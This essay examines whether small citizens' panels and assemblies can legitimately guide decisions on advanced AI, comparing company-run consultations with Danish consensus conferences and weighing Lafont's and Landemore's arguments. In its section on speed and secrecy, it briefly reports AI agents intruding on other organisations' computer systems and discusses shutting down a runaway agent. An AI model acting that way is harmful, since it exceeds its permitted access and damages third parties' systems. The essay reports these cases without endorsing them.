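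*Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from Stanford CDDRL, the research centre that houses the lab, covers the forum of October 2024. About 900 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey considered how AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user) should behave. Participants from each country deliberated separately. They read background material, discussed 19 proposals in small groups and sent questions to experts in plenary sessions. As in a deliberative poll, about 1,000 others answered the same surveys without deliberating and served as a comparison group.

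The participants wanted to choose actively whether an agent remembered their past behaviour, and wanted agents to be open about the tasks they carried out. They also became more interested in AI and, in several countries, much more positive about its benefits. In Turkey the share who used it rose from nearly 70% to 84%. Learning about a useful technology may simply have this effect, but the result also suits a company that wants people to use its AI, so it matters who writes the briefing material and picks the experts. The summary does not mention any decision by Meta that followed from the forum.

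### How much power the companies handed over

The table compares these projects with the Danish method. It describes the ten OpenAI grant projects only in general terms because their procedures differed.

| Process | Who chose the participants | Did they question experts? | Did they talk to one another? | Who set the question | Did anyone have to answer publicly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish consensus conference | The Board, from volunteers after a random mailing | Yes, and they helped to choose them | Yes | The panel, within the Board's topic | No, though parliament received the report |
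| Collective Constitutional AI (2023) | The researchers, through a survey company | No | No, but they voted on one another's statements | The researchers; participants could add statements | No; the researchers published the results and data |
| OpenAI grants (2023) | The grant teams | Varied | In some projects | The teams, within OpenAI's theme | No stated duty; OpenAI published lessons |
| OpenAI's Model Spec study (2025) | OpenAI | No | No | OpenAI, which selected the prompts | No stated duty; OpenAI reported what it adopted and rejected |
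| Meta's forum (2024) | The organisers, with a separate sample in each country | Yes, in plenary sessions | Yes | The organisers, who supplied the proposals | No stated duty |

OpenAI reported which changes it had adopted, which is a fuller response than the Danish parliament was required to give any panel. But OpenAI did this voluntarily and could decide not to next time.

Ovadya and colleagues offer a way to measure how much power an organisation gives up. Their Democracy Levels framework has six levels:

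- L0: the organisation decides alone.
- L1: a public process informs the decision, but the organisation chooses the question and interprets the answer.
- L2: the process produces a complete decision, which takes effect unless the organisation changes or vetoes it under rules set in advance.
- L3: the decision is binding, provided that it is feasible and within the agreed subject.
- L4: binding processes start automatically when a certain condition occurs, such as the planned release of a model.
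- L5: democratic bodies also decide when and how to use such processes.

They rate Meta's forums on AI as L1 and say that Collective Constitutional AI was arguably a move from L0 to L1. It could have been L2 if Anthropic had fixed its rules for editing and accepting the public's principles beforehand. By the same definitions, OpenAI's Model Spec study belongs at L1, because OpenAI's staff interpreted the results and decided what to do with them.

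A Danish consensus conference would rank no higher than L1. The decision-maker normally also chooses the question at that level, but the Danish parliament did not choose the questions for these conferences. A company could likewise give up control of the agenda without making any recommendation binding.

A higher level is not always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that an organisation can bind itself to a bad decision if the participants are poorly informed or unrepresentative. For example, making the 2023 public constitution binding would have been hard to justify because the people who voted on it had not heard from experts or discussed it.

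### Whether companies should run these processes

In *AI has a democracy problem. Citizens' assemblies can help*, Stilgoe (2024) argues that AI is too important to leave to technology companies. He welcomes their attempts to involve the public but thinks the companies are interested in "questions of design, not regulation". He thinks they want society to agree on a set of values to which they can align their systems, and that politics rarely produces such neat agreement.

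The first criticism fits the record well. In the main experiments, companies asked participants how a chatbot or an agent should behave, but not whether to build a more powerful one, how quickly, or under whose supervision. Anthropic's 2025 survey did cover regulation, and 71% of respondents wanted the government involved, but the survey gave them no part in the decision. Huang and colleagues say their own work could distract from the need for public input into how companies are run.

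The criticism about consensus applies less to OpenAI's 2026 dataset, which deliberately records conflicting views. But a company still has to choose its model's default behaviour, and OpenAI based its 2025 changes on preferences shared across the crowd.

The case for company involvement is largely practical. Ovadya and colleagues, two of whom worked at Meta, point out that AI companies know their systems best and can act faster than regulators. AI also crosses borders, and some governments are undemocratic. Companies could test new methods of participation for governments to adopt once the methods had matured. They accept that government action is crucial, but do not think it is enough.

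It also argues that sharing some decisions would hurt a company much less than later regulation, an antitrust breakup or a loss of public trust. This argument may well persuade executives, but it should worry anyone who shares Stilgoe's concern, because it gives companies a reason to offer participation in the hope of avoiding regulation.

### Landemore's three-stage plan

Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford who advised OpenAI's grant programme, wants the companies to do far more. She would prefer to begin with in-person deliberation around the world, but fears that AI is developing too quickly for that. Her plan therefore starts with what can be done fastest:

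1. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI, which each have around a billion monthly users, would ask people what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models would combine the answers into a draft global constitution within months, and could show where regions disagreed.
2. People would discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators, and could replace parts of it.
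3. Citizens' assemblies would meet locally and nationally, ideally alongside referendums. A global assembly, which the UN could convene, would then approve, amend or replace the earlier text.

She cites Ireland's citizens' assemblies and France's Citizens' Convention on Climate as precedents for the third stage, but does not mention Denmark. For the first two stages she relies on the companies' own experiments, and says Anthropic's researchers have already proved that the first stage can work.

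Collective Constitutional AI is only a partial precedent for the consultation Landemore proposes. It involved 1,002 people from one country, recruited to resemble its adult population, and a simple formula selected the statements. Landemore's consultation would involve a vast number of users who chose to take part, and AI models would write the summary. Anthropic's 81,000 interviews are a closer precedent, but they produced a description of people's hopes and fears rather than a set of rules.

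Landemore also complains that Anthropic did not use what it had learned. She says that a small internal team wrote the new constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, with help from the model and a few outside experts but without the tens of millions of people who talk to Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors and acknowledges colleagues and external reviewers, which is consistent with her account. Landemore wants the next revision opened to the public. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and security, the document appears to invite public review, but it remains to be seen whether outsiders will have any real authority to change it.

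Landemore acknowledges that the AI users in her first stage may not represent humanity, so their draft would have limited legitimacy. She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion instead of discarding the documents.

The models that summarised the answers would have biases too. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found some models more secular or more individualist than any society. It would also be hard to check how a model had turned millions of answers into a text. Several models debating one another might leave a better record, but a few companies would still control them all.

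The second and third stages are meant to correct these faults, but Landemore schedules them only as time allows. If AI develops as quickly as she fears, the world would have only the first draft, written by the companies' own models from their users' answers. That draft would not be legally binding. She compares its force to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and suggests that those who refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or favourable supplies of chips. Those penalties would work only if the companies and governments that control the research and the chips agreed to impose them.

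## Whether a small citizens' panel can legitimately guide decisions on advanced AI

The case for letting a citizens' panel guide decisions on advanced AI depends on four claims:

1. Some of these decisions turn on values and on how much risk people will accept, so the public should have a say in them.
2. Lay people can judge such questions well once they have had time to learn.
3. A small group chosen by lottery can stand in for the public.
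4. People outside the group therefore have reason to accept its judgement.

The claims get harder to defend further down the list. Someone can believe that the public should have a say, and that ordinary people are capable of judging the issues, and still see no reason to accept what 14 strangers agreed on over a few weekends.

### Whether the public needs another say

Engineers can estimate how likely a new model is to help somebody build a weapon, but they have no special authority on how much of that risk is worth taking for faster medical research. Most of the people who bear the risk do not work for AI companies. In a talk summarised in DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance*, the organisation's Claudia Chwalisz similarly argues that experts can say what is possible, but that it takes public deliberation to say what is desirable.

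Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, agrees that AI should be under democratic control but opposes involving more people in more decisions about it. He argues that wider participation meets no real demand for legitimacy and duplicates what existing institutions already do. It also takes time and money, which the most marginalised people have least of, so it can create new injustices. He adds that it produces moral blind spots and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that usually prompt calls for it. He would rather make the officials and agencies that carry out collective decisions more democratic.

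In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) give the best reply to the charge of duplication. A parliament that requires generative AI systems to watermark their output has not thereby decided that companies may replace translators with those systems, but companies will make that choice anyway. Laws always leave such gaps, and they still don't cover most decisions about how powerful a model to build and how quickly.

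One objection to public participation is that it takes too much of people's time and work. One proposed response is to pay participants and ask them to help govern AI, which takes less work than helping to design it. The objection is weaker against a Danish-style conference than against mass participation, because a small panel needs the time of only a few dozen people.

Wielinga and Buijsman argue mainly that people affected by AI deserve a voice, and decision-makers who take it seriously, even if the decisions stay the same. They cite a 2019 experiment in which people could discuss and change an algorithm's division of goods. Participants then thought the process fairer, although 80% of the groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that participants may have realised that the algorithm had already found the best division. A bigger problem with applying the result to citizens'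 panels is that the people who found the process fairer had taken part in it, whereas a panel gives a voice only to its members.

Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* that eight common sceptical arguments are misconceived, though they accept that democratising AI may have real drawbacks. Their view of the sceptical arguments seems about right. Himmelreich gives good reasons against asking everyone about everything, but does not show that companies should settle the largest unregulated questions by themselves.

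### What lay people can judge

Ter-Minassian (2025), in *Democratizing AI Governance*, argues for a mixture of expert leadership and public participation. The paper's case for expert leadership is that scientists establish facts by testing rather than voting, that popular accounts exaggerate both the dangers and the benefits of AI, and that the technology changes faster than democratic bodies can deliberate.

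Her main evidence that lay people can still cope with a technical subject is the French Citizens' Convention on Climate. In 2019, 150 citizens chosen by lottery began working out how France could cut its emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030. They met for seven sessions over several months, with legal and technical help, and produced 149 proposals. This shows that ordinary people can write detailed policy, though the number of proposals doesn't show whether they were good. Some members also felt that the experts were steering them, a problem that had also come up in the Danish and Belgian panels.

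Speed and secrecy pose greater difficulties for a citizens' panel on AI than they did for the climate convention. Hendrix (2026) notes in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* that AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' computer systems in 2026. Three weekends would be too long to wait for a panel to work out how an agent had got in, and investigators might need details that would help another attacker.

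A proposal from August 2026 would divide the work among citizens' assemblies, specialists and officials. Assemblies would say what society values and how much risk it will bear. They would also set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and judge afterwards whether institutions had acted legitimately. Specialists would diagnose technical incidents, and officials would respond to them within those limits. For a runaway agent, for example, an assembly could decide beforehand when a company must shut its agents down and whom it must tell. Engineers would find the fault. If the company took a week to report it, an assembly could later ask why.

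This division is sensible, but facts and values cannot be fully separated. Choosing a discount rate, a seemingly technical matter debated at the Danish conference of 2003, involves an ethical judgement. Value judgements also depend on facts. How much risk people will accept from a new model depends on how large they think the risk is, and AI researchers disagree enormously about that. A panel that heard from an expert who put the chance of catastrophe at 20% could reach a very different view from one whose expert said 0.1%, even if the members of both had the same values. Limits set in advance also go out of date, so an assembly would have to meet again as the technology changed. The records that the company or agency hands over also limit how good a review can be.

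Lay people can therefore do a good deal of this work, provided that somebody makes them hear the disagreement among experts.

### Whether 14, 60 or 100 people can stand in for the public

If organisers pick people entirely at random, the chance that a group making up a share *p* of the population has nobody on a panel of *n* members is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The results for small panels are not reassuring:

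| Panel | Group's share of the population | Chance that the group has no member |
|---|---|---|
| 14 people, as in a Danish conference | 5% | 0.95¹⁴, or about 49% |
| 60 people, as in the Belgian panel | 5% | 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5% |
| 100 people in a global assembly | 1% of humanity | 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% |

One per cent of humanity is more than 80 million people, roughly the population of Germany.

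Small panels can also misrepresent the majority view. If 60% of the public would support a proposal after proper deliberation, a random panel of 14 would still fail to produce a majority for it about 31% of the time, with ties accounting for about half of those failures. A panel of 60 would fail less than 8% of the time. These figures assume that members decide independently, but in practice they spend days talking to one another, and one persuasive member could sway much of a panel of 14.

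Organisers rarely choose a panel purely by chance. In stratified selection, they reserve places so that the panel matches the population on chosen traits. The French convention used six: gender, age, social background, education, type of area and region. This can guarantee a seat to a group that chance would often leave out. Lafont opposes giving panels the power to decide, but says in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (2017) that stratified random samples include marginalised people better than almost any other political body.

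But organisers can only reserve places for traits they thought of and could measure. On AI, the people who matter most might be illustrators who have lost work, or patients waiting for a drug that AI could help to find, and neither group appears in a census table. A Danish panel's 14 members are also too few to cover the 18 combinations of two sexes, three age bands and three levels of education. A group with 5% of the population is due 0.7 of a seat, and one person cannot represent the disagreements within the group. Stratification also does little to correct for people declining the invitation if they differ from those who accept in ways the organisers did not measure.

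A panel can bring in a wide range of experience. One with 60 or more people can also give a rough idea of what an informed public would think, but a panel of 14 is too small for that.

### Why anyone else should accept the result

Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, thinks that even a perfectly representative panel would not give people outside it a reason to obey its decisions. Supporters say that a panel is both a filter, because deliberation improves people's opinions, and a mirror, because its members resemble the public, but Lafont argues that it cannot be both.

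If people should trust the panel because it makes better decisions, there is no obvious reason to fill it with a cross-section of citizens. Experts might do better, and so might a group that excluded the people most likely to be biased, as courts do when selecting juries. The same argument would also count against letting uninformed people vote in elections. If people should trust the panel because it resembles the public, that resemblance holds only at the start. The process is meant to change its members' minds, and by the end they no longer think like most of the public, who haven't gone through it.

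Resemblance is also a limited basis for trust because a panel that mirrors a divided country is itself divided, so its majority cannot resemble everyone. Lafont points out that a person who trusts Oxfam on poverty cannot also trust the opposite advice from the Chamber of Commerce. To decide whether to trust the panel, outsiders would need to know which side it had taken and compare that with their own views, so they would be relying on their own judgment rather than the panel's.

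In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) calls deference "blind" when people have no reason to expect the decision to match their own interests, values and aims, as when a voter picks a candidate by tossing a coin. A voter who knows nothing about pension law can still sensibly follow a party that shares her values, so ignorance of the subject does not make deference blind. Lafont thinks that following a panel's majority simply because it is the majority is as blind as tossing a coin.

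Lafont goes too far in this last step, where she says that outsiders have no more reason to think the majority shares their values than that the minority does. If a large, fair sample splits 70 to 30, about 70% of the public would probably have sided with the majority after the same deliberation. Someone with no idea which side she would have taken therefore has good reason to bet on the majority. Lafont concedes a similar point in her reply to the political theorist Robert Goodin, where she accepts that it would not be blind to follow majority rule in the belief that it most often gets you your way.

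Her objection is much stronger for people who already know they hold unusual values. Someone with firm religious objections to creating artificial minds can expect to lose on most panels, and a figure of 70% gives them no reason to accept the result. The objection is also stronger for a small panel, because a vote of 9 to 5 is weak evidence of how the public would divide.

In her 2020 book *Open Democracy*, Landemore argues that elections favour people with unusual advantages, whereas a lottery gives everybody the same chance of serving. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) applies this idea to AI. It begins with a long tradition of public participation that includes New England town meetings, Indian village assemblies and Brazilian participatory budgeting. People generally take part in these by turning up, so the examples support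 participation better than they support lotteries. In a global assembly of 100 chosen by lottery, by contrast, each person's chance of a seat would be about one in 80 million.

The comparison with elections does show that Lafont's standard is demanding. Many voters live under governments they voted against, but they can campaign to remove those governments, while a panel has usually disbanded by the time anybody objects. *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024), a blog reply to Lafont, suggests pairing a lottery-chosen chamber with an elected one, so that the public could examine each law before it passed. That would answer much of her objection, but largely because the elected chamber would restore the voters' control.

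Lafont discusses a survey by Pow, van Dijk and Marien, which found that people outside an assembly were more willing to accept its decision when they thought its members were like them. Respondents wanted members who shared whichever of their traits mattered most to the issue, but they also wanted members from the opposing camp. Lafont rightly says that a survey cannot settle whether people ought to defer to an assembly, but this one suggests that a panel on AI and jobs would have trouble winning acceptance if none of its members had a job at risk.

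### Advising, setting the agenda and deciding

Lafont's objection applies fully only when a panel decides. On the Democracy Levels scale of Ovadya and colleagues, it starts to apply at L2, where a panel's decision takes effect by default. If 100 people could permit or forbid the training of a model, billions of others would have to live with a choice they had no way to contest.

A panel that sets the agenda has less power. It might require a parliament to debate licences for the largest models, or a company's board to answer a question in public. Nobody has to obey the panel's opinion, so people outside it give up much less. They could still complain that the panel's subject took the place of one they cared about more, but elected politicians would remain responsible for the result.

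An advisory role is the easiest to justify, and Lafont recommends some forms of it. If a panel comes to a different view from the public after learning about a subject, a minority can use the result to challenge the majority and reopen the debate. She objects only when people treat the advice as a substitute for thinking. If voters with no opinion backed a proposal in a referendum because a panel endorsed it, support might rise from 65% to 80%. The losing side would then face what looked like overwhelming public agreement, although some of those voters had only followed the panel.

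The danger with advice is that decision-makers can ignore it. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) studied what happened when three governments asked for public comments on AI policy. These were open calls, not lottery panels, and few people responded: 326 in the United States, 73 in Colombia and 510 in Australia.

The American call for comments concerned AI models that anyone can download. It asked nine main questions and 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. In its final report, the agency said it had sought comments but did not show how they had influenced the report. Colombia gave people just over a week to comment on its AI roadmap. It published the final version six days after the deadline, with the draft's structure and content intact. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that it had analysed the comments carefully and used the relevant ones,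 but the roadmap did not identify any resulting changes.

Australia did more, holding roundtables and an online town hall, publishing an account of what it heard, and linking the comments to specific measures, including a temporary expert group to design safeguards for AI. Aaronson and Moreno still conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. That seems harsh on Australia, though the government's decision to answer public comment by appointing experts gives their conclusion some support.

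A panel chosen by lottery would fix some of these faults by reaching people who never read government notices and giving them time to learn. But it would not make a minister act. France's president promised to submit the climate convention's proposals "without a filter", and Ter-Minassian reports that the government then weakened several of the main ones. Requiring the government to reply publicly to each recommendation, with reasons, would give panels more influence without forcing anyone outside them to obey.

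### A global assembly as a witness between rivals

In September 2026, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, offered a different reason to set up an assembly. They argue that it could help rival companies and countries trust one another enough to slow down.

Landemore and Tang begin by noting that the leaders of the AI race say they want to slow down. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". But each American company fears the others, and the United States and China fear each other. Landemore and Tang think the fear between the two countries sustains the fear between the companies, because "If we slow down, China wins" is the main argument against binding rules at home.

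They compare this to a stag hunt, a problem game theorists take from Rousseau. A party of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and then the stag escapes. Every hunter would rather share the stag, and would leave only for fear that another will leave first. The stag is a pace of development slow enough to make AI safe, and the hare is the lead that one company or country can gain by racing ahead.

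Rivals need to trust each other to slow down together. Suppose, for illustration, that a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each of two rivals, racing is worth 3 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. If a rival thinks the other will keep the deal with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average, so it beats racing only when *p* is above 75%. Cooperation is harder with more players. With five companies, each needs the other four to hold back, and if each of the four is 90% reliable, they will all hold back only about 66% of the time.

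Reassurance can therefore be enough to change what the players do in a stag hunt. If racing while the other side waits were worth 5, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma and reassurance would not be enough, because each rival would do better to race whatever it believed about the other.

Landemore and Tang say that reassurance requires both verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Verification has begun, with Anthropic and OpenAI both promising to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic announced in October that six staff of the evaluator METR had received it, and OpenAI announced in November that it had agreements with four organisations. But evaluators are unlikely to reassure a competitor, let alone a rival government, if the companies engage them and define the risk thresholds they use. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly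 that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of both companies and governments.

An international citizens' assembly chosen by lottery would have some advantages in credibility. Its members would not own AI companies or be seeking office, and nobody could bribe them before they were selected. A finding by 100 people from dozens of countries would also be harder to dismiss as American or Chinese propaganda.

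Rival governments might not believe a global citizens' panel. Its members could not inspect a data centre or read training records themselves, so they would have to rely on technical evaluators. The Chinese and American governments would first want to know who had picked the evaluators, and whether they could get into secret government projects as well as companies. Panel members would also be vulnerable to pressure from their governments. A panel of 100 that matched the world's population would have about 17 people from China and four from the United States. American officials would notice that the organisers could hardly recruit in China without its government's consent, and that the Chinese members would have to go home afterwards.

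The plan also assumes that governments would prefer a joint slowdown to a race. President Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", as Hendrix reports. He also said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology, according to *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026). If he means it, the United States is in something closer to a prisoner's dilemma, where it would race whatever its rival did and a trustworthy witness would not change its choice. But he may be bargaining, and leaders who distrust a rival have good reason to sound keen to win.

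American voters disagree with their president on this. Hendrix compares five national polls from 2026, each worded differently, in which between 55% and 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. An assembly that reached the same view after weeks of study might strengthen their case. It would then be putting political pressure on its own government, which may be more realistic than reassuring a foreign one.

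Landemore and Tang object to the existing evaluators partly because companies define the thresholds of acceptable risk. Their argument leaves open a narrower task that an assembly could also take on, which is helping to define those thresholds, since that is a question of values. Inspectors answerable to both governments could then check whether anyone had crossed them.
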